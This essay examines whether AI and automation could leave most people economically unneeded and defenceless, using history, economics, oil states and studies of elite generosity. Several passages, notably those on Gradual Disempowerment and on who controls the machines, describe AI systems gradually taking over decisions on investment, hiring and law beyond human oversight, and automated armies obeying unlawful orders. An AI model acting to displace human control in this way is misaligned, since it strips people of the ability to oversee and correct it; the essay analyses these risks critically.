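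Buchanan limits his account to societies where some people resist and rulers do not rely on force alone. A population that could not win would probably meet neither condition. He thinks people evolved a sense of when to submit as well as when to resist, and that believing resistance is futile can be enough to stop them from resisting. If they submitted, rulers would have little need to persuade them. Automated policing might also end rulers' need for human soldiers, which would leave even fewer people to persuade. Buchanan's account therefore suggests that one major source of more inclusive moral ideas would disappear, though he does not say this himself and does not claim that all moral change comes from contests between rulers and people who resist them.

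The powerful would still need moral rules among themselves, since an elite whose members cheat one another may fall apart. But those rules need not cover anyone else. Buchanan notes that early legal systems may have applied equality before the law only within the elite.

Old ideas might help harmless people more than new ones. Buchanan points out that philosophers first used the idea of natural rights against kings, and that campaigners later used it to persuade free people in Britain and America to act on behalf of slaves. This argument could work even if the slaves were not strong. However, abolition is not a clear example of help for harmless people, because slaves in Haiti had overthrown their masters, and a large revolt in Jamaica shortly before Parliament abolished slavery in 1833 had frightened many people in Britain.

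Moral ideas can also die out. Few people now believe in the divine right of kings, which gave way to the view that rulers have to earn their power by protecting their subjects. Human rights could lose support if no powerful group found them useful, although sincere believers might sustain that support for a long time.

### From neglect to hostility

If the powerful ignore a harmless population, they might stop ignoring it when it protests. In 2001 landless Adivasis built huts outside the government's offices in Kerala's capital and stayed for about seven weeks, until the government promised them land, but it then handed over very little. In 2003 hundreds of Adivasi families occupied part of the Muthanga wildlife sanctuary, and police opened fire while clearing them out. A protester and a policeman died.

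Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict the broken promise, because the government had less reason to keep its word once the protesters had gone home. The occupation illustrates another problem for unneeded people. Since they cannot strike, they may have to block a road or occupy land to get attention, which looks much more like an attack than a strike does. People who had overlooked them may then see them only as a danger.

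To show that protest turned neglect into hostility, a historian would look for evidence that officials and newspapers paid the group little attention before it protested and began to describe it as dangerous afterwards, while equally poor groups that stayed quiet were still ignored. Comparing the alleged danger with the real one would also help. In 1932, for example, thousands of unemployed veterans camped in Washington to ask for early payment of a bonus for their First World War service. They were mostly peaceful, but the army drove them out with tanks and tear gas, and General Douglas MacArthur told reporters that they were on the verge of revolution. Congress voted to pay the bonus four years later.

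People who don't protest can also become targets if others resent the cost of keeping them alive. Irish landlords had this motive for evicting tenants whose poor tax they had to pay. During the First World War, German asylums cut rations, and about 70,000 patients died, mostly from hunger and disease. In 1920 a lawyer and a psychiatrist published a book calling for doctors to kill incurable patients, partly because of the cost of their care. In 1940 and 1941 the Nazi government gassed about 70,000 patients, and officials calculated how much food and money this had saved.

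These patients were harmless, and most had no power to protest. Buchanan and Powell could reply that the Nazis saw them as a threat, as "parasites" and carriers of bad genes. But fear of bad genes cannot explain why the Nazis also killed patients whom doctors had already sterilized. Historians who studied the patient files that still exist found that patients who could do useful work were much more likely to live, which suggests that cost mattered a great deal.

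If people are hostile to a group because they resent paying for its support, hostility should rise when that support becomes more expensive or when taxpayers become poorer, even if the group's behaviour has not changed. Those who cost the most should face the most hostility. Giving people a little help may therefore sometimes expose them to more hostility than giving them none.

The German case also shows that people can oppose hostility toward those who cannot resist it themselves. In August 1941 the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen denounced the killings from the pulpit, and Hitler stopped the gassing programme later that month. Hitler may have stopped it partly because he feared losing Catholic support during the war. Asylum staff went on killing patients with drugs and starvation, methods that attracted less attention.

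### How indifference could last

For the powerful to go on ignoring a harmless population, several things have to remain true:

- The population can survive without help. Otherwise its members will die, leave or become desperate.
- It occupies nothing that powerful people want.
- Any support it receives costs too little for anyone to resent.
- It cannot disrupt anything the powerful care about, or does not try.
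- No politician or rival within the elite can gain by recruiting its members or by blaming them for something.
- No influential group comes to care about them.

Some of these conditions conflict. People who live without help need land, water or some other resource that somebody powerful may come to want, while people who have no such resource need support that somebody has to pay for. The condition about rivals is also hard to meet, because elites often quarrel. Buchanan notes that members of a ruling coalition sometimes defect and join the resistance. A politician who needs supporters might also find them among people everyone else has ignored.

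Indifference to harmless people lasts only as long as every condition for it holds. If there were a 1% chance each year of the indifference ending, the chance of it ending within 50 years would be about 40%. Others could then begin to support these people or attack them.

The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, meet most of the conditions. They live by fishing, hunting and gathering on a small island that few outsiders want, and the Indian government forbids anyone to visit. The ban is partly meant to protect them from diseases to which they have no immunity, so the government is not indifferent to them. They are also not entirely harmless, since they shoot arrows at people who land.

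## Whether AI would make most people unneeded and harmless

Outsiders can ignore the people of North Sentinel Island because the islanders feed themselves. Most people elsewhere buy their food with money they earn, and their employers and governments have reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Several writers argue that AI could remove those reasons.

In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned of a "useless class" of people who would be unemployable as well as unemployed. He later added that irrelevance is much harder to struggle against than exploitation. This fits Wright's account of why exploiters hold back, since weavers can put pressure on an employer by slowing down or walking out only if the employer needs their work.

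Later writers have worked out the economics and politics in more detail. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems and robots will do nearly all the work people are now paid for, and do it more cheaply.
2. Governments and the owners of the machines will then have no need of most people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or customers.
3. Automated surveillance and weapons will make revolt hopeless.
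4. A small human elite will control the machines, and not the public or the AI systems themselves.

If all four premises are true, most people will be like the old man on the bench, who neither helps nor hinders anyone with power. But the argument needs every premise, so someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about 24%.

### Replacing human work

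In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, explains why he expects AI to differ from earlier machines. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. As machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices, because they could still do many things that machines could not. Amodei thinks AI will substitute for human thinking in general, so it will also be good at the new jobs people would otherwise move into. Somebody who lost a junior job in finance could once have tried consulting or law, which need similar abilities, but AI may disrupt all three at once.

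People have also kept their jobs by doing whatever a new machine did badly. Amodei expects this to help less with AI, because companies look for the weaknesses in each model and train the next one to overcome them. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

He accepts that many firms will adopt AI slowly and that physical work may last longer than office work, but thinks these will only delay the change. A more serious objection is that replacing most work is very different from replacing all of it. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), point out that hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. Suppose robots could do everything in a hospital except reassure frightened patients. Hospitals with cheap robots would compete to hire people who could do that, which would raise those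 workers' pay.

Trammell and Patel think this has been the usual pattern, but expect it to end once machines can do every essential task. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) includes a simplified projection in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines have taken over all the work. If that is right, the change could come with little warning, and good wages would not mean that workers were safe.

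### How far replacement had gone by the end of 2026

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests whether AI can complete paid projects from start to finish. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes its 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

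The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026. Part of the rise came from the way testers ran the agents. In July the leading agent, which ran on Claude Fable 5, could spend up to $150 on each project, and a second agent checked its work and sent it back for correction. A business could do the same, so the improvement matters in practice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a newer version of the model, released in November, is better at coding, reasoning and vision, so the July score probably understates what agents could do by the end of the year.

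In July clients would still have rejected more than four-fifths of the work, and the index leaves out in-person jobs. For *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor looked for AI tests that cover the tasks in 923 American occupations. Only 208 had even one task with five or more test questions, including 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. We can therefore learn little from high scores about whether AI could replace a nurse.

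The American labour market did not look like one in which most people were becoming unneeded. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment was 4.0%, and Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports little or no change in any major industry. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. A broader measure, the share of adults in work, was 59.3%, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Average hourly pay had risen by 3.0% in a year.

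Freelance work gives an earlier view of what AI may do. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Education, job history and client ratings also became less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while price became more useful.

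An experienced translator in such a market may still find work, but less sets her apart from a beginner. In Tooby and Cosmides's terms, she is useful but easier to replace, so she can lose leverage well before she loses her income. Other freelancers have gained. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, found that projects related to AI had larger budgets and took more hours.

### Low pay, no living wage and no value

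Calling workers "unneeded" may mean that their pay is low, that it is too low to live on, or that nobody wants anything they can offer. Economists have a good argument that people can still be valuable to employers even if machines are better at everything. The argument is much weaker as a reason to think people will earn enough to live on.

The argument rests on comparative advantage. Suppose a computer can write 1,000 product descriptions or check 100 invoices in an hour, and Rosa can write one description or check one invoice in that time. Although the computer is far better at both, every invoice Rosa checks frees enough of its time to write ten more descriptions. If each sells for 5 cents, her hour is worth 50 cents to the computer's owner, and he gains by hiring her for anything less.

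Rosa cannot live on 50 cents an hour in a rich country. If sending her the invoices and correcting her mistakes costs the owner 60 cents an hour, he will not hire her. Amodei similarly argues that if AI systems are thousands of times more productive than people, even a tiny cost of dealing with people could cancel the gain from hiring them.

The economist Pascual Restrepo develops the same reasoning into a model of the whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though some supplementary work may be left to people. In simplified notation, total output in the long run is

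Y = A(Q + hL)

where Q is the amount of computing, L is the number of hours people work, h is the amount of computing that would reproduce an hour of human work, and A is what a unit of computing produces. An hour of human work then earns Ah, the value of the computing it saves. The share of output that goes to workers is hL / (Q + hL).

Suppose the wage, Ah, is $20. When computers do as much work as people, workers get half of total output. When computers do 99 times as much, workers get 1%, but the wage is still $20. Wages could therefore stay the same even if labour's share fell towards zero, as Restrepo predicts. Wages would fall if programs learned to do people's jobs with less computing but became no better at other work. If they needed only a tenth as much computing, the wage in this example would be $2.

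In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call Restrepo's predictions striking, but note that the predictions are about a world with abundant computing. While computers are scarce, their owners have more reason to save them for valuable work and leave the rest to people. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin compare this to trade between people and ants. Ants are small and weak, but they might still do useful work that people would rather not spend time on.

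Whether a wage is enough to live on also depends on prices. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing too expensive even as other goods become cheap. Something similar happened to horses. American farmers kept about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. A horse could still pull a plough in 1960, but for most farmers its work was no longer worth the cost of feeding it.

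People have an advantage that horses lacked, because other people often want a human to do the work. Parents may prefer a human teacher, and concertgoers may not want to watch a robot play the cello. Amodei is sceptical of this argument too, though he is less sure of his reply here. His sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found that Anthropic's AI, Claude, had a better bedside manner than the people treating her.

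Even if the preference lasts, it creates paid work only for people whose customers have money. If 10,000 very rich families each employed 100 nannies, cooks and musicians, they would provide a million jobs, far too few for a country the size of the United States.

People whom the rich don't need would still be valuable to one another, but being unneeded by the rich could still be disastrous for them. A barber and a baker could go on exchanging haircuts for bread, however cheaply a robot could do both jobs. But they would also need flour, fuel and somewhere to live, which they might not be able to get if the rich owned all the land and energy. They would then be in a similar position to Irish tenants whose landlords wanted the land for cattle.

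### Taxpayers, soldiers and customers

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they depended on them for taxes and military service. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If most tax revenue came from AI profits and machines did most of the fighting, a government would lose little revenue or military strength by letting its schools decay.

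In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful actors who get their income from AI will have little incentive to invest in ordinary people, as is already true of some governments with oil revenue. Education would no longer produce useful employees, and supporting the unemployed would bring them no return.

Companies need only customers who have something to give in return. Some people argue that companies will always need customers, since consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy and most consumers get their money from work. But a bakery owner who gave his unemployed neighbours £100, and then sold them £100 worth of bread, would have the same money as before and less bread. Owners as a group can do better by producing for one another. They might build houses, spacecraft or more computers, and the economy could keep growing while most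 people bought less.

A better objection is that a government can have reasons to look after people who give it nothing in return. Severely disabled people already receive support that is hard to explain by their usefulness. Drago accepts the general point. He told the Limitless Podcast that losing the incentive to care about ordinary people doesn't guarantee that the powerful will stop caring. The curse is therefore an argument about incentives, and it doesn't establish how much of people's present protection depends on those incentives.

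People in poor countries may stop being economically useful to the owners of the machines, and they have never had a vote in the countries where those owners live. Trammell and Patel write that for about 75 years poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment made their underused workers much more productive. Full automation would remove this advantage. If a clothing company moved its sewing from Bangladesh to automated factories in Texas, the Bangladeshi workers could not vote out the politicians who decided how to tax those factories.

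### Whether revolt would be hopeless

Governments also look after people because they fear them. Kulveit and colleagues describe revolution as a last resort that restrains even dictators, and think a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it became a serious threat. Amodei says this could begin with a government recording conversations in public places on a huge scale and using AI to transcribe them and work out which citizens were loyal. He thinks such recording would probably not violate the US Constitution.

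A government's own forces can also refuse to protect it. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds joined them instead, and the tsar fell within days. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei warns that a fully automated army of drones could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. He also worries that a handful of people could operate such an army without anyone else's cooperation.

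Engineers could build machines that refuse some orders. Amodei wants the law to put autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts and legislatures as well as commanders. A drone that would not fire on a crowd without lawful authority might protect people as well as a reluctant conscript does. But this safeguard would work only if the government could not remove it, and a government planning to seize power would have a strong reason to try.

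Trammell and Patel object for a different reason. They think real power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI may spread destructive power widely, for instance by helping more people make biological weapons. They hope that, with some imagination, a society could keep ordinary people powerful enough to have a say in its laws. They compare this to exercise, since people once got fit through physical work and can go to the gym now that most work is easier.

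This objection shows that unneeded people might not be harmless, but the danger they pose would do little to protect them. A strike helps workers bargain because their union can call it off when the employer gives way. Nobody can promise on behalf of millions of people that none of them will release a virus, so the elite would gain little safety by making concessions to them. It might instead watch them more closely or lock them up, as the threat account would predict. A virus would also kill many of the people it was meant to help.

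Access to dangerous AI may be unequal too. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations have to apply for Mythos, the same model with access for beneficial work in those fields. These restrictions are sensible because they make it harder for a murderer to get help, but they also mean the public would not have the same tools as the organizations Anthropic approves.

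The order in which machines replace different kinds of work may matter more. If AI takes over office work before robots can control a riot, many people could be unneeded but still dangerous for years. Amodei seems to expect something like this. He warns of public anger and perhaps civil unrest, and tells billionaires that if they oppose a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite has the most reason to make a lasting concession during a period like this. If automated policing comes first, such a period may never come.

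### Who would control the machines

Ownership of the companies most likely to benefit from AI is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. About half the wealth of the poorer half of the population is in housing, and ordinary houses contribute nothing to automated production. Fortune (2026) reports that a handful of laboratories in the United States and China dominate AI development, and quotes Amodei as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with this concentration of power.

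Personal fortunes have grown as well. Amodei notes that John D. Rockefeller's wealth was about 2% of American national output in his day. The same share would now be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote.

However, owning machines does not give someone full control of them, because owners rely on courts and police to protect their property, and a government can tax it or restrict its use. In 2026, American export controls interrupted the testing of Claude Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index, leaving 22 of the 240 projects unfinished. As long as voters can remove the officials who make such decisions, the public has some control over AI, even if it owns very little of it. If voters could no longer remove them, these officials' power over AI would make them part of the elite.

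Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people of every class could lose control to AI systems. A company whose managers check each decision may lose business to one whose managers let AI decide. Over time, AI systems could come to make most decisions about investment, hiring and law, too quickly and in too much detail for anyone to follow. Even the richest shareholders might then have little say in the goals the economy serves, though they might still receive dividends.

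If AI systems took power from a human elite, that elite might also become unneeded. Neel and Lassetter's work on irrelevance and Buchanan and Powell's account of threat concern human minds, so they could help predict whether a human elite would neglect the people it did not need. They would be a poor guide to AI systems that did not share human fears or loyalties.

This loss of control is far from certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. A war, a chip shortage or a new law could interrupt that progress and give people time to respond. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that debates about the economics of AI often depend on key unstated assumptions. One such assumption in the argument about unneeded people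 is that owners will keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

The elite could also be larger than assumed in the argument. If a tenth of Americans owned enough shares to live on, they would number more than 30 million, and many of them would have parents, cousins and friends who owned nothing. Those ties would make it harder for the owners to overlook everyone else. But Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become more concentrated without strong redistribution, because the richest people tend to save more and earn higher returns. Wide ownership might therefore protect the first generation of unneeded people more than it protects their grandchildren.

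## Whether elites would support people they do not need

Grandchildren who inherited no shares would depend on what the owners of the machines gave them, or on what a government made the owners give. Some people predict that owners with no use for these grandchildren and no reason to fear them would still support them. Others predict that the owners would neglect them, or remove them.

The blogger Scott Alexander expects some elites to support people they do not need. His Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) addresses well-paid people in Silicon Valley who worry about falling into a "permanent underclass". He thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to end up with everything. Even if they did, he says, his readers would be fine because some oligarchs would give away part of their enormous wealth. He jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in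 one of Dario Amodei's galaxies.

Drago and Laine's argument about incentives points towards neglect, which could happen without a famine. A government might keep paying a basic income but let rents and food prices rise faster than the payments. Recipients could buy a little less each year, and fewer of them would have children.

*Extinction and Utopia* (2024), a short post on a personal blog, predicts that elites will remove the masses because they will find them more trouble than they are worth. Its author thinks the world's population could fall to a few million or less. Low birth rates might do this in a century or two, and elites could use "other means" if that seemed too slow. The post offers no evidence about what elites want.

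### Frase's exterminism

The socialist writer Peter Frase gives the best-known account of removal. In *Four Futures* (2011), he imagines that machines do all the necessary work and describes four possible societies, which differ in whether resources are plentiful and whether people are equal.

| | Plentiful resources | Scarce resources |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Communism: people take what they want and work only if they enjoy it | Socialism: everyone gets a ration of energy and materials |
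| Hierarchy | Rentism: owners of patents and copyrights charge everyone else for using the machines | **Exterminism: the rich kill the poor** |

Frase's argument about exterminism starts with capitalists and workers having needed each other. Once robots make workers unnecessary, the rich face poor people who might seize their property. The rich could buy them off, but Frase thinks this encourages people to demand more, as he believes happened under the post-war welfare state. The rich could also retreat to gated communities and private islands, but the poor might one day break in. Frase concludes that only killing the poor would remove the danger permanently.

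Each step of this argument depends on fear. An elite whose machines had made revolt hopeless could refuse the crowd's demands or leave the crowd outside the wall. So Frase's scenario is a version of the threat account, and it gives little reason to expect an elite to kill harmless people.

Frase's later book hints at another motive. In a review, Szetela quotes Frase as writing that when the ruling class no longer depends on workers, the poor are "merely a danger and an inconvenience". A ruler may attack people who are only an inconvenience, such as villagers on land the ruler wants, without fearing them. Szetela also says that Frase is not interested in which future is most likely, so Frase should not be counted as predicting exterminism.

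Frase returned to the subject in *The Rise of the Party of Death* (Jacobin, March 2020), arguing that ruling classes who had to choose between losing profits and losing lives during the COVID-19 pandemic were choosing death. But employers who wanted people back at work wanted their labour, so this was closer to exploitation than to abandoning people they did not need. In the same month, Congress voted to send most American adults $1,200, whether or not they had jobs.

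Frase expects the rich to keep the poor alive if resources are plentiful. Owners in his rentist society want customers who can pay licence fees, so as a class they gain from giving people money. Each owner, though, would rather leave the giving to others. Some owners may also enjoy power over people, and hire servants to show their status even though robots could do the work. The servants would then be useful, and would have to keep pleasing their employers.

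### The arithmetic of cheap generosity

Alexander's forecast depends on generosity being cheap. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* (Astral Codex Ten), he writes that the world may become so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, would let even the poor live like kings.

Giving 8 billion people $10,000 a year would cost $80 trillion. World output was about $118 trillion in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), which uses World Bank data. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects about $126 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries, the projection is about $223 trillion.

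| World output | Share needed, at market exchange rates | Share needed, at purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|
| As projected for 2026 | 63% | 36% |
| Ten times larger | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| A hundred times larger | 0.63% | 0.36% |

The right-hand column is the better guide if the aim is to give everyone what $10,000 buys in the United States. In either column, the cost is enormous today but would be small in a much richer world.

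How soon supporting people would take only a small share of elite income depends on economic growth. At 3% a year, close to the recent rate, the world economy would take about 78 years to grow tenfold and 156 years to grow a hundredfold. At 30% a year, it would take about 9 and 18 years. People could lose their jobs well before supporting them became cheap, and an elite willing to pay 0.6% of its income might refuse to pay 40%.

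A simple model shows how much an elite would have to care. Suppose it receives all of the world's output and chooses how much to give away so as to maximize

u = log(Y − G) + w log(G)

where Y is its income, G is the total it gives and w is the weight it puts on everybody else's welfare compared with its own. The logarithms mean that doubling an income always adds the same amount of welfare, so an extra million matters less to someone who already has a great deal. The elite then does best by giving

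G = wY / (1 + w)

If w is 0.01, the elite cares a hundred times more about itself than about everyone else put together, and it gives away about 1% of its income. At today's output, that comes to $156 a year for each of 8 billion people. In a world a hundred times richer, with the same w, it comes to $15,600. For each person to get $10,000 a year, w would have to be about 1.7 today, 0.07 in a world ten times richer and 0.006 in a world a hundred times richer. But if w is zero, the elite gives nothing, however rich it becomes.

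So wealth can make up for weak concern but not for indifference. The model also rests on the assumption that owners value each extra dollar less as they get richer. If each dollar mattered as much to an owner as the one before, he would give nothing unless he valued a stranger's dollar as highly as his own. Frase observes that nobody can spend a billion dollars on himself, yet some hedge fund managers earn that much in a year and keep trying to earn more, because money also brings power and is a way of keeping score. An owner who compares his wealth with that of other billionaires may never feel that he has enough.

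Generous owners might also prefer other causes. One could give half his fortune to his old university and animal shelters, and nothing to people without work.

Foreign aid helps test whether elites would support people they do not need, because the recipients cannot vote in the countries that pay for it. Rich countries give about 0.3% of their national income. The same share of a world economy a hundred times larger than today's would be about $38 trillion, or $4,700 a year for each of 8 billion people, which is more than four times the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. This is encouraging, but aid is partly a tool of foreign policy, and several large donors cut it sharply in 2025.

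### Rivals and land

Even 1% may seem too much to an owner with rivals. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes. One fortune grows by 10% a year, and the other grows by 9% because its owner gives away some of the returns. After a century, the first owner is 2.5 times as rich as the second. If giving lowers growth by five percentage points instead of one, the first owner is about 105 times as rich.

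Trammell and Patel expect wealth to keep concentrating among those who save the most. If it does, generous owners could lose control of the economy even if nobody tries to take it from them. The generosity of rich people today would then be a poor guide to how the owners behave a century from now. Trammell and Patel think a global, highly progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become more philanthropic than they have ever been.

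Rivalry matters less if all the owners have to pay. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that taxes already work roughly this way, since rich citizens pay for a legal system that makes other rich citizens pay too. They also imagine a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which the owners of robots cooperate only with owners who make an annual payment to everyone else. But a shock could upset this arrangement, or the owners could renegotiate it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Even a tax would be hard to enforce between hostile countries, because each would suspect the other of spending the money on weapons.

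Capital owners may not be secure themselves. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people who contribute little could keep living off their capital in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start and the law protected their property. An elite losing its position would have less to share and might be less willing to share it.

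The arithmetic also holds only if $10,000 still buys the same things, and it may not if machines outbid people for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land. If the economy and the rent on the land that feeds one person both grew a hundredfold, feeding that person would take the same share of output as it does now.

Rents might not rise that far. Trammell and Patel think land could become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories began to fill the world, but for now the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. People could put panels in deserts or at sea, and might learn to grow food on less land. Still, expensive land would raise both the cost of supporting unneeded people and, as in the model of a ruler deciding whether to attack, the gain from driving them out.

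Alexander imagines that artificial wombs and robot nannies might let one person have thousands or even millions of children. If each child received a basic income, somebody would have to limit how many children people could have, so even generous support might give the authorities a great deal of control over the people who receive it.

### Support that can be withdrawn

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that people can now refuse to work if the pay is too low, but that nothing would stop a government from halving their basic income once nobody needed their work.

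Something like this has happened in Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could vote, which unneeded people might not be able to do, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore the full payment. Even so, the legislature did not return to the old formula.

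Trammell and Ho compare ways of making support harder to withdraw. With a basic income, citizens control the machines only through the politicians they elect. A sovereign wealth fund gives the state shares in companies, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. If citizens own the shares themselves, they can collect dividends without going through the state. The most extreme option is a "kill switch" that would let each citizen shut down a piece of valuable equipment, much as workers shut down a factory by striking.

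The kill switch is a helpful example because it would give people leverage that did not depend on their work, though Trammell and Ho know that it sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous. Shares give less leverage, since a government could confiscate them, but confiscating property usually meets more resistance than cutting a payment in the annual budget. An elite that no longer needed or feared people would have no selfish reason to give them shares or a kill switch, so people would have to get these earlier.

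### What studies show about elites

Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues (2015), in *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite*, studied 208 students at Yale Law School, whose graduates often hold power later. According to Harvard Law School's *Economic Inequality*, they tested the students in 2007, 2010 and 2013 and compared them with other Americans. Participants repeatedly divided money between themselves and an anonymous person, and the researchers varied how much the other person gained for each dollar a participant gave up.

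Varying the price of giving helps separate the desire for the largest total from the desire for equal shares. Someone who wants the largest total will give a lot if each dollar she gives up becomes three dollars for the other person, but will keep her money if each dollar becomes only 30 cents. Someone who wants equal shares will keep giving even at 30 cents, because she then has to give up more to bring the other person level.

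The Yale students favoured efficiency over equality by about four to one, according to Boston University. The ratio was about three to two among Berkeley undergraduates, and American adults in general were about evenly split. The Yale students were also more likely to be selfish, although ScienceBlog notes that the overwhelming majority called themselves progressive. Choices in the game seem to be related to choices outside the laboratory, since students who favoured equality were more likely to take jobs at nonprofit organizations, according to the abstract reprinted by Bownds (2015) in *The wealthy are different from you and me*.

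People who care about efficiency might not give in Alexander's future, even though giving would be cheap for them. It would be cheap because they are so rich, whereas giving was cheap in the game because each dollar became several for the recipient. In Alexander's future, a dollar given away is still only a dollar to the recipient, so an owner who wanted the largest possible total might prefer to spend the money on another robot factory.

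The students were also dividing small sums with someone who might have been as well off as they were. Some of those who kept the money might have given it to a person who was starving.

Research on class more generally is a little more hopeful. *Social class and prosociality* (2025) combines 1,106 results from 471 studies to test whether people of higher class are more or less inclined to help others. The studies had 2.34 million participants in total, and people of higher class were slightly more prosocial, according to the Institute of Psychology, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), whose researchers led the work. This finding counts against the common belief that being rich makes people selfish.

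The advantage may depend on the kind of help. Richer people seem more willing to help when it costs money than when they meet the person in need face to face, which fits the finding that they spend less time looking at strangers. An AI elite would mostly be paying for people it never met, which is the kind of help richer people seem readiest to give.

Few of the 2.34 million participants can have been billionaires, and we cannot infer from a small difference between managers and cleaners how someone with a trillion dollars would behave. The participants also had no power over the people they helped. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue are a better test of what rulers do when they have money and little need for their subjects' taxes.

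### Rulers who live on oil

Norway is the best case for optimism. When it found a large oilfield in 1969, it had been a democracy with strong unions for decades. The state taxes oil profits heavily and puts its oil revenue into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government usually spends only about 3% of the fund's value a year, mostly on the same public services that taxes pay for. Oil wealth made Norway's rulers less dependent on taxpayers without making them noticeably less democratic or generous.

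But Norwegians were still needed. Oil and gas make up roughly a fifth of the economy, most adults have jobs, and unions can bring the country to a halt. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a great deal of unearned income, but its income has never been almost entirely unearned.

The Gulf monarchies depend much more on oil and give their citizens little or no say in choosing the government. They have still offered citizens free schools and hospitals, cheap fuel, help with housing and undemanding government jobs. The rulers are generous partly because they are afraid. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on wages, housing and benefits.

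The treatment of migrant workers in the Gulf is hard to explain by usefulness. Only about a tenth of the people living in Qatar are citizens. Migrants build the stadiums, drive the taxis and look after the children, while many citizens do work that the state could easily do without. Yet migrants receive few of the benefits that citizens get, and usually have to leave the country if they lose their jobs and cannot find others. If rulers looked after people according to how useful they were, migrants would get more than citizens.

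So a ruler may support people whose labour he does not need if he considers them his own people. This could help unneeded citizens of a country that controls AI, but it would not help people elsewhere. Giving 340 million Americans $10,000 each a year would cost $3.4 trillion, a little over a tenth of American output, and an American government could call that generous without sending anything to Bangladesh.

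Rulers can also change their minds about who belongs. Kuwait has long refused citizenship to tens of thousands of stateless people known as the Bidoon, many from families that have lived there for generations. Since 2024, when the emir suspended parliament, the government has also revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

Equatorial Guinea is the worst of these cases. Teodoro Obiang seized power there in 1979, and foreign companies began pumping large amounts of oil in the 1990s. By the mid-2000s, income per head was among the highest in Africa, but a 2006 survey found about three-quarters of the population living in poverty. The government spent heavily on roads and buildings and little on health and education. A French court later convicted the president's son of embezzling public money, some of which he had spent on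 a Paris mansion and sports cars.

Equatorial Guinea had only about a million people, and its president, Teodoro Obiang, could have supported them all with the country's oil income. He mostly neglected them, though his police also jailed and tortured opponents. The oil companies brought in many of their own skilled workers, so his income did not depend on educating local children.

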